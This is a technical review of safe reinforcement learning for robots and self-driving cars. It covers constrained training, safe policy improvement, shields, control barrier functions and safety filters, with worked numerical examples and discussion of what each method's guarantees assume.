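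Researchers are also fine-tuning *vision-language-action (VLA) models*, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that success rates on four real-world tasks rose from about 30 to about 90 percent within 200 practice episodes. *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 100 percent success on three tasks after 101 minutes, but the robot completed a chain of 12 operations only half the time. If the operations were independent, a 94.4 percent success rate on each would give that result.

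*BEE* (2026) keeps the large model frozen and learns how people correct its proposed movements. It follows the corrections closely in directions where they are consistent and allows more freedom where they vary. The method succeeded 91.2 percent of the time on average across three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5 and 42.1 percent for two other methods that used the same amount of online data.

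The operator is an important safeguard in this kind of training. Researchers often report the *intervention rate*, the share of steps during which a person controls the robot. A rate of 5 percent means three minutes of control in an hour of training, but the operator may still have to watch for the whole hour. If the operator takes half a second to react, an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels 12.5 centimetres in that time.

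HIL-SERL adds a safeguard that does not depend on the operator. In tasks that involve contact, its low-level controller makes the arm behave like a spring and limits how far away the target position can be. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 1 centimetre, for example, the arm would push with at most about 10 newtons, whatever the policy requested. This limit does not apply to fast movements, where the policy commands forces directly. The reward depends only on whether the robot completes the task, so a policy is not penalised for scratching a part before fitting it correctly.

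*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the operator's corrections with automatic ones. Its method reached 100 percent success at least as quickly as HIL-SERL in five of six tasks. That comparison is about training time, so it does not show that a robot can safely practise unattended.

### Predicting a failure and taking over

*Failure-Aware RL* aims to prevent failures that would require a person to step in, such as breaking an object or pushing it out of reach. Before online fine-tuning, it trains three components offline: a task policy, a recovery policy that steers the robot away from danger, and a *world model* that predicts the next few steps. The world model learns partly from recorded failures.

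Whenever the task policy proposes an action, the world model imagines the next H steps and adds up the predicted violations:

risk = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γᴴc_H

Each c is the predicted violation at one step, between 0 and 1, and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and the predictions for three steps are 0, 0.1 and 0.3, the risk is 0.09 + 0.243, or about 0.33. This is above a threshold of 0.2, so the recovery policy would choose the action in place of the task policy. The task policy keeps learning online, while the world model and the recovery policy stay fixed.

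In four simulated tasks, the method had 43.6 percent fewer failed episodes on average than Uni-O4, a fine-tuning method without this protection. The researchers also replaced each safety component in turn. One variant used a simpler risk estimate that did not simulate future steps, and another used the world model to plan an escape instead of calling a recovery policy. The table gives the average number of failed episodes during a million steps of fine-tuning:

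| Simulated task | Full method | Simpler risk estimate | Planned escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Hit a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object around a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The full method did best in every task, but its advantage in the vase task is uncertain because its failure count varied by about 711 between runs. Even the best result includes hundreds of failures, which would be damaging outside a simulator. Three standard constrained-training methods, starting from the same pre-trained policy, earned less than half as much reward in every task.

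On a real Franka arm, failures over 50 training episodes were 73.1 percent lower than with Uni-O4. This figure counts time steps spent in failure, so one long failure can count more than several short ones. Average return rose by 11.3 percent from its level before fine-tuning. Uni-O4's return rose by about 15 percent by the same calculation, but it started lower and finished behind in two of the three tasks.

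The protection works only if the world model detects the danger in time and the recovery policy can still avoid it. For each real task, a person spent 30 to 60 minutes recording demonstrations, some of which steered the arm into failures it seemed likely to encounter. A kind of failure missing from those recordings may get a low risk score. Fine-tuning can also lead the task policy into states missing from the training data of both the world model and the recovery policy, which stay fixed.

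*Failure-Aware RL* includes a theorem about how much the policy's reward improves, but it does not bound the number of failures. The theorem assumes that the recovery policy chooses a safe action with high probability in every state. For a new robot or task, someone would have to establish this assumption separately.

### A failed task and an injured person

Whether a robot completes its task does not show whether it is safe. An arm could crush a hand in its path while inserting a peg correctly, whereas dropping a plastic peg may harm nobody. Walking robots pose a further problem because cutting the power makes them fall. A 50-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 40 centimetres releases about 200 joules.

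*SafeFall* (2025) trains a humanoid to fall with less damage, for example by bracing with its elbows. In a test with an unfamiliar walking style, the method roughly halved peak joint and contact forces, although the researchers had to retrain the fall predictor. These forces measure damage to the robot, and a posture that protects its components could still bring its weight down on a bystander.

Harm to people is also harder to include in training than damage to objects, because researchers can record an arm knocking over a vase but cannot deliberately record it injuring someone. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually represent people as simple agents with predefined movements, and a policy may exploit those assumptions. For example, a self-driving car might learn to rely on other drivers making room because simulated drivers always do.

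Public data on injuries involving learned robot controllers appear to be scarce. Calculating an injury rate would require the number of injuries, the hours robots spend near people, and a record of which robots use learned controllers. Laboratory success rates provide none of these, whereas Waymo's mileage and recall reports allow at least rough estimates for its cars. A short record without injuries would not show that a robot is safe, because by the rule of three, 1,000 injury-free hours near people would still be compatible with six injuries a year for a robot that works 2,000 hours annually.

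## What do safety-constrained training methods guarantee?

Accident records build up slowly, so researchers also try to include safety limits in training and prove that the resulting controller respects them. Most of these proofs establish a limit only on the average penalty for unsafe events, and they assume that the controller will run in the same environment that produced its training data.

### A reward to maximise and a cost to limit

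The standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It adds a cost for unsafe events to the states, actions and rewards of ordinary RL, and sets a budget d for that cost:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that a linear programme can find the best policy exactly if there are few states and all the probabilities are known. That policy may have to choose actions at random. Suppose a car can drive a route fast, for a reward of 10 and an average cost of 3 per trip, or slowly, for a reward of 5 and no cost. If the average cost per trip must not exceed 1, the best policy drives fast on a random third of trips, which gives an average reward of 6.67 and an average cost of exactly 1.

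### Lagrangian training

Most problems are too large for a linear programme, and the probabilities are unknown. Lagrangian training instead adjusts the multiplier λ, the price of cost in points of reward, by repeating three steps:

1. Train the policy to maximise reward − λ × cost.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
3. Add to λ a step size times (average cost − d), without letting λ fall below zero.

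In the car example, driving fast scores better than driving slowly while λ is below 5/3. With a step size of 0.5 and λ starting at 0, the first two rounds produce the fast policy and raise λ to 2. The third round produces the slow policy, which lowers λ to 1.5. Training then repeats a cycle of one fast round and two slow ones. The average cost over each cycle is 1, but no single round produces a policy with that cost. A developer who stops after a fast round will deploy a policy with a cost of 3 on every trip.

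*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, with the best penalty weight λ, the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. For the car, the best λ is 5/3, where reward − λ × (cost − d) is 6.67 for both the fast and the slow policy. This matches the best reward achievable within the cost limit d, but because the two policies tie, using this λ does not by itself make training mix them.

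Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that if the repeated steps continue forever, the long-run averages meet the constraints with probability 1, and the reward falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to the step size. They assume that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, rewards are bounded, each round's measurements are unbiased, and each round finds the best policy for the current λ. They stress that the result does not cover the policy left when training stops. They propose making λ an input to the policy and continuing to update it during use, which means the car would keep alternating between fast and slow driving on public roads.

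Training on recorded data is harder because the second step requires running the policy. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a random mixture of the policies from all rounds comes close to solving the constrained problem. Part of the remaining error shrinks with more rounds, and the rest is the offline learner's error, which depends on how well the records cover good policies. In practice, estimating a policy's cost from records is so unstable that their working version avoids it. That version picks λ from a few fixed values and updates the policy only a few times per round, whereas the main theorem assumes that every round ends with a near-optimal policy.

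### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), introduced by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), aims instead to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget.

Each update starts by running the current policy to estimate each action's *advantage*, meaning how much the action would raise or lower future reward or cost compared with the policy's usual behaviour. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the largest estimated gain in reward that keeps the estimated cost within the budget. The policy must also keep its action probabilities close to the old ones, with an average difference (the KL divergence) of at most δ. If no policy meets both limits, the update only reduces cost.

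The second limit is necessary because the estimates come from states that the old policy visited, while the new policy may visit others. It leads to a bound on the cost after an update:

expected cost ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state, ignoring sign. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound lets the policy exceed its budget by up to 1.3 when γ = 0.9 and by up to 140 when γ = 0.99. If each step's cost is at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100 when γ = 0.99, so the bound guarantees nothing in that case. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep every policy within the budget, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

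The working algorithm replaces the reward and cost estimates with linear approximations calculated from a limited number of runs. Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that the bound leaves out errors in these estimates. In simulated tasks, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept costs close to the limit throughout training. Lagrangian training often overshot or undershot the limit, and its costs spiked when a four-legged robot learned to run. CPO's good results in these tests are therefore experimental evidence, much like those of the humanoid robot trained by Mestres and colleagues. If training takes place in a simulator, the bound applies only to that simulator.

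### Two policies with the same average cost

Even perfect enforcement would not cure the weakness of average limits described earlier. Suppose the budget is 1. Policy A has a single unsafe step, with a cost of 1, in every episode. Policy B costs nothing in 99 percent of episodes and 100 in the other 1 percent. Both have an average cost of 1, so both pass. Other kinds of constraint separate them:

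| Constraint | Example | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average at most 1 | Passes (1) | Passes (1) |
| Chance | Cost above 5 in at most 5% of episodes | Passes (0%) | Passes (1%) |
| Tail risk | Average of the worst 5% of episodes at most 5 | Passes (1) | Fails (20) |
| Worst case | Cost never above 5 | Passes (1) | Fails (100) |
| Per state | No unsafe step at any time | Fails | Fails |

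B would meet the chance constraint even if each of its rare episodes had a cost of a million. The tail-risk constraint, usually called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), also accounts for severity. A policy that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the chance constraint with the same limit and percentage.

Tangri and Calliess designed their method, Canary, to enforce a chance constraint using only the average and variance of the cost. Canary uses Cantelli's inequality to turn these two numbers into an upper limit on the probability of a high cost. For policy B, whose cost has an average of 1 and a variance of 99, the upper limit on the probability of a cost of 5 or more is 86 percent, but the true probability is 1 percent. Canary would therefore reject B, and it can also reject policies that a developer would accept. Of the methods they tested, only Canary reliably met the chance constraint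 in all three simulated environments.

Rare costs are hard to detect under any of these constraints, and a stricter constraint helps only if the data contain the events it is meant to prevent. For example, about 37 percent of 100-episode samples from policy B contain no costly episode. In those samples, the measured average, variance and tail risk are all zero, so B appears to pass every test in the table.

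Per-state constraints can reveal danger before any violation occurs. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as *feasible* if some policy can avoid every violation from there on. A car that needs 22.5 metres to stop and can't steer around a stopped van is already in an infeasible state when it is 20 metres from the van. A collision count wouldn't rise until the impact, at least a second later.

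Keswani and colleagues train a network on recorded data to estimate which states are feasible, meaning that violations can be avoided from them. Their policy pursues reward in states that appear feasible and tries to reduce violations elsewhere. The policy met the cost limits in all their benchmark tasks, but the network can still misclassify an infeasible state as feasible. Developers therefore often enforce hard limits with a separate safety filter.

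### Safe policy improvement

*Safe policy improvement* instead aims to produce a policy that does about as well as an existing baseline, such as clinicians' usual treatment, or better. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected reward should be no more than a small margin ζ below the baseline's.

One widely used algorithm, SPIBB, changes the baseline policy only where there are enough records. Suppose doctors treating a certain kind of patient give a low dose half the time, a medium dose 40 percent of the time and a high dose 10 percent of the time. If only the high dose has too few records, the new policy still gives it to 10 percent of patients and gives the rest whichever of the other two doses has the higher estimated value. If the high dose is dangerous, the new policy is just as likely to give it as the doctors were.

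Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that SPIBB (Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping) assumes that the baseline policy is safe but does not guarantee it. They also say that a tight guarantee requires prohibitively many records of each action. But in their experiments, SPIBB could change an action's probability once its number of records exceeded a threshold of three or seven.

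They combine SPIBB with a *shield*, which here removes dangerous actions during training. The shield first calculates an interval for the probability of each possible transition between states. For each action, it then calculates the chance of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one, assuming the least favourable probabilities in those intervals and the safest possible choices afterwards. It removes the action unless this chance is above 1 − θ. The experiments used θ = 0.2 in three benchmarks and 0.01 in the fourth.

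The theorem by Galesloot and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action their shield permits is acceptable in the real environment. An action is acceptable if taking it and then continuing in the safest way reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − θ. The trained policy uses only permitted actions, but it does not have to continue in the safest way. Suppose an action has a 19 percent chance of causing an accident and is followed by a choice between a safe route and the same risky action again. With θ = 0.2, the shield permits the risky action every time, and a policy that takes it five times has a 65 percent chance of an accident. The theorem therefore does not limit the risk of a whole run to θ, and Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that their shield does not account for risk already taken.

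The theorem also assumes that developers know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and that every state has at least one acceptable action. If a state has none, the working version permits the action closest to the threshold and others near it, and the guarantee no longer holds. This can easily happen when records are scarce. If 1,000 possible transitions share a total error allowance of 10 percent, three records give a margin of ±1.28 around each estimated probability, which is wider than the range from 0 to 1. With 100 records the margin is ±0.22, and with 10,000 it is ±0.02.

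In four simulated benchmarks, the shield nevertheless helped most with small datasets. In the largest benchmark, a maze with about 118,000 states, even the worst 1 percent of training runs with the shield produced better policies, on average, than typical runs without it. The shielded version had an advantage in this comparison because it receives information about unsafe states and possible transitions that ordinary SPIBB does not use.

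### Provably Lifetime Safe RL

*Provably Lifetime Safe RL* (PLS) covers training and early use. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) first train a policy offline to imitate recorded actions, given a target for the total reward and another for the total cost. The user can then adjust the policy's behaviour by changing these targets. However, the actual cost often differs from its target. For example, a target of 20 might produce a cost of 45.

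PLS therefore leaves the network unchanged after offline training and adjusts only the two settings. It measures the results of each pair it tries and uses them to fit a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the cost of other pairs, with error bars. It tries a new pair only if the estimated upper limit on that pair's cost is within the budget. The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, where Δ is the allowed chance of failure, every pair PLS tries has an expected cost within the budget.

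This requires a first pair of settings already known to be safe, and the two-worlds argument shows why some such knowledge is necessary. The cost must also change smoothly with the settings, at no more than a known rate, and the error bars must be valid. A separate theorem justifies using Gaussian processes when the environment is almost deterministic and the records include runs with results near the chosen targets. Under a third theorem, PLS finds nearly the best settings, but the policy may still be far from the best possible.

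PLS kept the average cost below the limit of 20 in all nine simulated robot tasks. Each of six other methods exceeded the limit in at least one task. One of them used the same kind of network as PLS but set the target cost to the limit, and it exceeded the limit in two tasks. In one of these, its average cost was about 45, compared with 15 for PLS. Wachi and colleagues still warn that a few unsafe deployments may occur, because the guarantee is probabilistic and an accurate Gaussian process isn't always possible.

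### Sampling-Based Safe RL

After offline training, PLS changes only two numbers, whereas *Sampling-Based Safe RL* (SBSRL; Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps improving the whole policy. SBSRL learns a model of how the world responds to actions. The data leave this model uncertain, so SBSRL samples many plausible versions of it. In every version, the next policy's expected cost must be below the budget by at least a safety margin. A further constraint makes the policy visit uncertain situations if it would otherwise learn too little.

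With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy used during learning then has an expected cost within the budget. Under a second theorem, learning ends after a finite number of episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those the learner can reach by safe changes from its starting point.

The safety proof assumes that random disturbances follow a normal distribution and that engineers know a limit B on the error of their initial model. They must also have a policy that is safe in every world within that limit. Finally, SBSRL must draw enough versions for at least one to be close to the real world. The number M required by the proof is

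M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n × (B²/2 + φ)))

where n is the number of state variables and φ grows as the required match becomes closer. Even with φ set to zero, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 21 versions for 4 variables and about 18 billion for 45. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice.

The theorem does not apply to the version of SBSRL tested on a remote-controlled race car with 45 input values, because that version replaced the Gaussian process with a small group of neural networks. After offline training on real drives, the car learned to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres. Across three training runs, SBSRL improved the reward and kept costs within the limit throughout, while a version that used only the networks' average prediction had higher costs.

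### Offline Guarded Safe RL

Medicine rarely allows this kind of practice, so *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy entirely on patient records. Its method, OGSRL, adds two kinds of constraint. One limits how often the policy leaves the region of patient states and doses that the records support. The other limits medical dangers, which in the sepsis experiment are oxygen saturation below 92 percent and urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. Like conservative Q-learning, OGSRL discourages unfamiliar doses, but it also discourages familiar doses that would lead to unfamiliar patient states.

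By the first theorem, the learned region probably lies inside the region that the records support. A policy that meets the first constraint therefore stays inside the supported region for a chosen number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ − β, where δ and β are allowed failure probabilities. By a further theorem, a policy trained with slightly tighter limits also meets the medical limits for real patients and earns a nearly optimal reward, with probability at least 1 − 2β − 4δ. This bound is only 70 percent when δ and β are both 5 percent. The proof also requires the patient model to become accurate as records accumulate, and the medical limits apply to expected total costs rather than to each patient.

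The formula seems to underestimate the number of records needed. It depends on the gap between two tolerances for points outside the region. For a gap of 0.01, it requires only 13 records for 95 percent confidence, although the region in the sepsis experiment has 15 dimensions (13 patient measurements and two doses). Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15,000 independent records for the same gap.

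Yan and colleagues tested OGSRL on records from 18,923 intensive-care stays. They replaced the region's theoretical definition with a simpler approximation and used CPO to train the policy. The policy almost never agreed with clinicians' decisions without the limit on leaving the region, but agreed 55 percent of the time with it. Estimated mortality was 1.4 percent, compared with 6.3 percent for standard care. This estimate comes from patient records, so it cannot establish a real benefit.

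### When the world no longer matches the data

The error bars in these methods account for limited data, but they assume that conditions stay the same. More data make the error bars narrower, which can make them less likely to cover a change in conditions. Suppose a braking manoeuvre fails 1 percent of the time on dry roads and 20 percent of the time on ice. With the margins calculated above, 100 dry-road records give an upper limit of 23 percent, which happens to be above the failure rate on ice. With 10,000 records the limit is 3 percent, and a policy that is safe for every failure rate up to 3 percent may be dangerous on ice.

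PLS and SBSRL also keep earlier conclusions as new data arrive, which is sound as long as the environment doesn't change. In PLS, the upper limit on a setting's cost can fall but never rise, so a setting judged safe on dry roads stays approved after the roads freeze. SBSRL keeps its sampled worlds within all earlier error bars, so new data cannot bring back a possibility that old data ruled out.

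The table gives each method's guarantee, its main assumptions, and how a change in the world can break it:

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | What breaks it under distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian training | Long-run average cost within the budget, but not for the final policy | Some policy meets the limits with room to spare; each round finds the best policy for its λ | The same driving costs more on ice, and a fixed policy does not adjust |
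| CPO | Expected cost after each update exceeds the budget by at most a stated amount | Accurate estimates from runs of the current policy | The estimates describe the simulator or the old conditions |
| SPIBB | With high probability, expected reward at most ζ below the baseline | Enough records of every action whose probability changes | The comparison no longer holds, and the baseline itself may be unsafe for new patients |
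| Shielded SPIBB | With high probability, every permitted action leaves a way to continue with risk at most θ | Known unsafe states and possible transitions; an acceptable action in every state | Real probabilities fall outside the intervals, or a new transition appears |
| PLS | With high probability, expected cost within the budget for all settings tried | A safe first setting; cost changes smoothly with the settings; valid error bars | Settings approved under old conditions stay approved |
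| SBSRL | With high probability, expected cost within the budget for every policy used in learning | A known limit on model error; a safe first policy; enough sampled worlds | The real world no longer resembles any sampled one |
| OGSRL | With high probability, the policy stays near the records for a set time and expected medical costs stay within limits | Records that support good treatment; an accurate patient model | Patients with familiar measurements respond differently to familiar doses |

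## Can a safety filter guarantee what the learned controller cannot?

A safety filter can guarantee that a car never hits an obstacle, even if nobody can predict what its learned controller will do. The filter checks each action before the car carries it out and replaces any that could make a collision unavoidable. Engineers prove the guarantee using a model of the car and its surroundings. If that model is right, the guarantee holds regardless of how the controller was trained or whether it is still learning.

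### A set of states and a rule for staying in it

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that is 10 metres from a stopped van has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. A filter must therefore also keep the car out of states where a collision has become unavoidable. To do this, engineers look for a *safe set* of states, each of which meets the safety requirement and has at least one possible action that leads to another state in the set. If the system starts in the set and the filter permits only such actions, the system never leaves it.

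If reaction time is ignored, a car that can brake at 6 m/s² stops from 20 metres per second in 20²/(2 × 6), or 33.3 metres. The safe set therefore contains every combination of gap and speed v where the gap is at least v²/12. A filter based on this set permits a speed of 20 metres per second with a gap of 40 metres.

The proof is sound, but it assumes the car can brake harder than it can on a wet road. If the road limits braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 66.7 metres to stop. Even if it brakes fully from 40 metres away, it hits the van at √(20² − 2 × 3 × 40), or about 12.6 metres per second (46 km/h). If the filter waits until the gap is 33.3 metres, the last moment its model allows, the car hits the van at 14.1 metres per second.

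### Shields: working backwards from a crash

If the model has a finite number of states, a program can check them all in advance. The resulting filter is called a *shield*. Suppose a car moves along a row of cells towards a stopped van at up to three cells per step, and braking lowers its speed by one before it moves. The program first marks every crash state, then marks any state from which every action leads to a marked state.

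With no free cells ahead and a speed of two, the car crashes even if it brakes, so the program marks that state. With two free cells and a speed of three, keeping speed causes a crash and braking leads to the state just marked, so the program marks this one too. With five free cells and a speed of three, keeping speed leads to a marked state but braking does not, so the shield allows that state but makes the car brake. The program stops when it finds no more states to mark.

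A shield can give the controller a list of permitted actions or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacement is easier to add to an existing controller, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the method, warns that it can disrupt learning. If the shield brakes in place of the controller, training must credit the resulting reward to braking, not to the action the controller proposed.

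To give an absolute guarantee, the program assumes the surroundings always do the worst thing the model allows. This can make the shield useless. If any brake command can fail in the model, no moving car in the row is safe, and the shield can only keep a stopped car where it is.

Probabilistic shields instead permit an action if the chance of a violation within a set number of steps stays below a limit, assuming the controller then acts as safely as it can. In the review's test, wind sometimes pushed a simulated delivery drone off course. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to take a long detour around a building, which lowered its reward. With limits of 3 and 5 percent, the drone could fly between buildings, and it learned faster than with no shield.

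### Control barrier functions

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a list of states quickly becomes impractical. A *control barrier function* (CBF) replaces the list with a formula h that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. For the braking car,

h = gap − v²/12

which is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. The filter lets h fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero:

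dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive number that engineers choose. When h reaches zero, the right-hand side is also zero, so h cannot fall any further.

The gap shrinks at speed v, and the acceleration u changes the speed, so for this car the inequality becomes u ≤ 6 × (αh/v − 1). At 20 metres per second and 40 metres from the van, h is 6.7. With α = 1, u must be at most −4, so the car has to brake at 4 m/s² or harder. At each step, the filter finds the permitted action closest to the controller's proposal:

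minimise (u − proposed u)², subject to u ≤ −4

If the controller proposes keeping speed (u = 0), the filter brakes at 4 m/s². If it proposes braking at 5 m/s², the filter leaves the action unchanged. With α = 1, the filter first overrides a proposal to keep speed when the gap falls to 53 metres, so the car slows gradually rather than only in an emergency. The same calculation works for steering and acceleration together, and a computer can solve it in real time if the controls enter the model linearly.

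Finding a valid formula is much harder than using one. A formula is valid only if, in every state where h is zero or positive, some action within the car's physical limits satisfies the inequality. Suppose the formula uses only the gap, and the filter lets the gap shrink by at most 20 percent per tenth of a second. At 20 metres per second the car covers 2 metres in that time, so the filter does not intervene until the gap is 10 metres. The car needs 33.3 metres to stop, so soon no possible braking can satisfy the rule, the optimisation has no solution, and the guarantee no longer holds.

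Two valid barriers can also conflict. A barrier for the van ahead might require braking at 4 m/s² or more, while a barrier for a truck close behind permits at most 2 m/s². The car can satisfy either barrier alone, but not both. Engineers often let the program relax a constraint with a penalty, so that it still produces an action, but this gives up the guarantee for that step.

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, tested three kinds of hand-built barrier on a simulated car on a race track. The car avoided collisions in only 68, 73 or 86 of 100 trials, depending on the barrier. The worst barrier accounted for the edge of the track but not for the limits on the car's controls. The best one combined several constraints, but nothing guaranteed that the combination was valid.

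### Computing the largest safe set

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the safe set instead of relying on an engineer's formula. It gives each state x a value V(x), which is the closest the system will come to failure under the best possible control:

V(x) = min(distance to failure now, max over actions of V(next state))

The calculation starts with the current distances and repeats this update until the values settle. States with a value of zero or more form the largest safe set. For the car 40 metres from the van, V is 6.7 metres, the same as h.

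The update resembles the Bellman update in ordinary RL, but it takes a minimum over time instead of adding up rewards. One dangerous moment therefore determines the value, however well the rest of the drive goes.

The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The race car of Wang and colleagues has five, and their grid contains about 159 million points. With the set computed on this grid as the filter, all 100 trials were free of collisions. Two more variables with 50 values each would increase the grid to about 400 billion points. About six variables is the practical limit on standard hardware without further simplification.

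Neural networks can approximate the value function for larger systems. In the same test, learned filters avoided collisions in 99 to 100 percent of trials, more than any of the hand-built barriers. But the safety proof no longer holds when the value function is approximate. *FAITH* (2026) acknowledges that its learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so its theory does not guarantee that the deployed controller is safe.

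Sampling can restore a weaker guarantee. Wang and colleagues simulated a more complex car from a million starting states, for two seconds each. This let them conclude with near certainty that at most 1 percent of the states in a reduced safe set lead to failure within two seconds. That falls far short of guaranteeing that the car never fails, and the result applies only to the simulated car.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

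A filter can also work without an explicit safe set if it has a fallback controller simple enough to verify, such as one that stops the car in its lane. Before permitting an action, the filter simulates one step of that action followed by the fallback. It permits the action if the simulated car stops without hitting anything, and otherwise switches to the fallback. After each permitted action, the car therefore still has a way to stop that was tested in simulation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes a more flexible version that plans ahead to a state from which a local controller can guarantee safety.

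The fallback limits what the filter permits. If the fallback can only brake, the filter rejects states from which the car could safely swerve. The car can also jerk at the edge of the safe set if control switches abruptly back and forth between the learned controller and the fallback.

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, leave a driving policy unchanged where it is safe on its own. Elsewhere, their method corrects the policy's actions if this can return the car to a state the policy can handle. In simulated urban driving, safety incidents fell by 48 percent. The method's safety guarantee covers only disturbances from which the car can recover, and in practice neural networks estimate which ones those are.

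### Distance rules for traffic

Moving traffic requires assumptions about other drivers too. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, states these assumptions in a set of formal driving rules. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

The following car travels at speed v, accelerates at no more than a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at no less than b. The car ahead travels at speed w and brakes at no more than c. If both travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and c = 8 m/s², the minimum safe gap is 22 metres. If a wet road halves the braking of both cars, the gap rises to about 34 metres.

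RSS aims to ensure only that a car does not cause a collision, so a driver behind can still run into it. Its assumptions about other cars can also fail. For example, a car that hits a wall decelerates much faster than the assumed limit of 8 m/s².

### Fine-tuning behind a filter

Policies often get worse when online fine-tuning starts. A valid filter can prevent this from causing accidents, because its guarantee holds for any policy. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the learner propose any action, then carries out the closest permitted one. It assumes that a rule already exists for deciding which actions are safe, but on a road, finding such a rule is most of the problem. Its main tests are Atari video games.

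Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, derived one for groups of self-driving cars. Their filter calculates the smallest clearance, B, that would occur if every car braked to a standstill along its route. It permits an action only if

next B ≥ (1 − λ) × current B

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If the cars start in the safe set, full braking always satisfies this inequality for every pair of cars and every lane boundary at once. The constraints therefore cannot conflict, and the filter always has a solution, a property called *recursive feasibility*.

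The simulations used maps of a real roundabout and intersection in Aachen, Germany, with 16 and 12 cars respectively. Xu and colleagues first tested filters on ten deliberately unsafe policies. With barriers that checked only one step ahead, there were still 0.25 to 1.22 collisions per kilometre, compared with 1.39 without a filter. Every collision with these barriers followed a step at which the filter's optimisation had no solution.

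They then fine-tuned each policy on both maps, which gave 20 runs for each filter. The last column of the table comes from the earlier test and shows how often the filter had to switch a car to full emergency braking:

| Filter | Collisions per km during fine-tuning | Collisions per km afterwards, with no filter | Fallbacks per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.29 | 0.59 | – |
| Best one-step barrier | 0.05 | 0.18 | – |
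| Backup barrier with a fixed horizon | 0 | 0.07 | 3.3 |
| Switching to the fallback | 0 | 0.04 | 65.7 |
| The new barrier | 0 | 0.04 | 3.3 |

Three filters kept all 20 runs free of collisions, but the fixed-horizon barrier lost its guarantee in 19 of them. At some point in each of those 19 runs, emergency braking by all the cars would have violated a required clearance, but that braking happened not to be needed. A collision-free record therefore does not show that a filter's guarantee held.

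Fine-tuning also penalised the policies whenever the filter changed their actions. With the new barrier, this cut collisions when driving without a filter from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. That is one collision every 25 kilometres, so the cars still need the filter after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that robot policies learn to avoid unnecessary corrections.

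In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) found that their learners stayed safe after training, so the researchers could switch off an overcautious shield. Switching it off replaces a proved guarantee with test results.

### What the driving study assumed

Xu and colleagues assume that their model describes the cars exactly. Their simulator uses the same model, so the tests could not reveal an error in it. Ordinary cars in the fine-tuning runs could always brake at 6 m/s², so they needed about 16 metres to stop from the speed limit of 50 km/h. On a road that allows only 3 m/s², they would need about 32 metres.

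The proof also requires every car to cooperate and to share its position and route without delay. The simulations contained no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. The guarantee applies at the moments when the filter checks the cars, ten times a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres between checks.

Another test replaced 1,264 recorded human-driven vehicles on the roundabout with filtered cars. None collided, and the median travel time fell by 14 percent. The filtered cars typically entered when the next circulating car was more than 1.4 seconds away, whereas human drivers waited for a gap of 3.9 seconds. The filter did not include right-of-way rules, so it allowed a car to make another brake as long as they did not collide.

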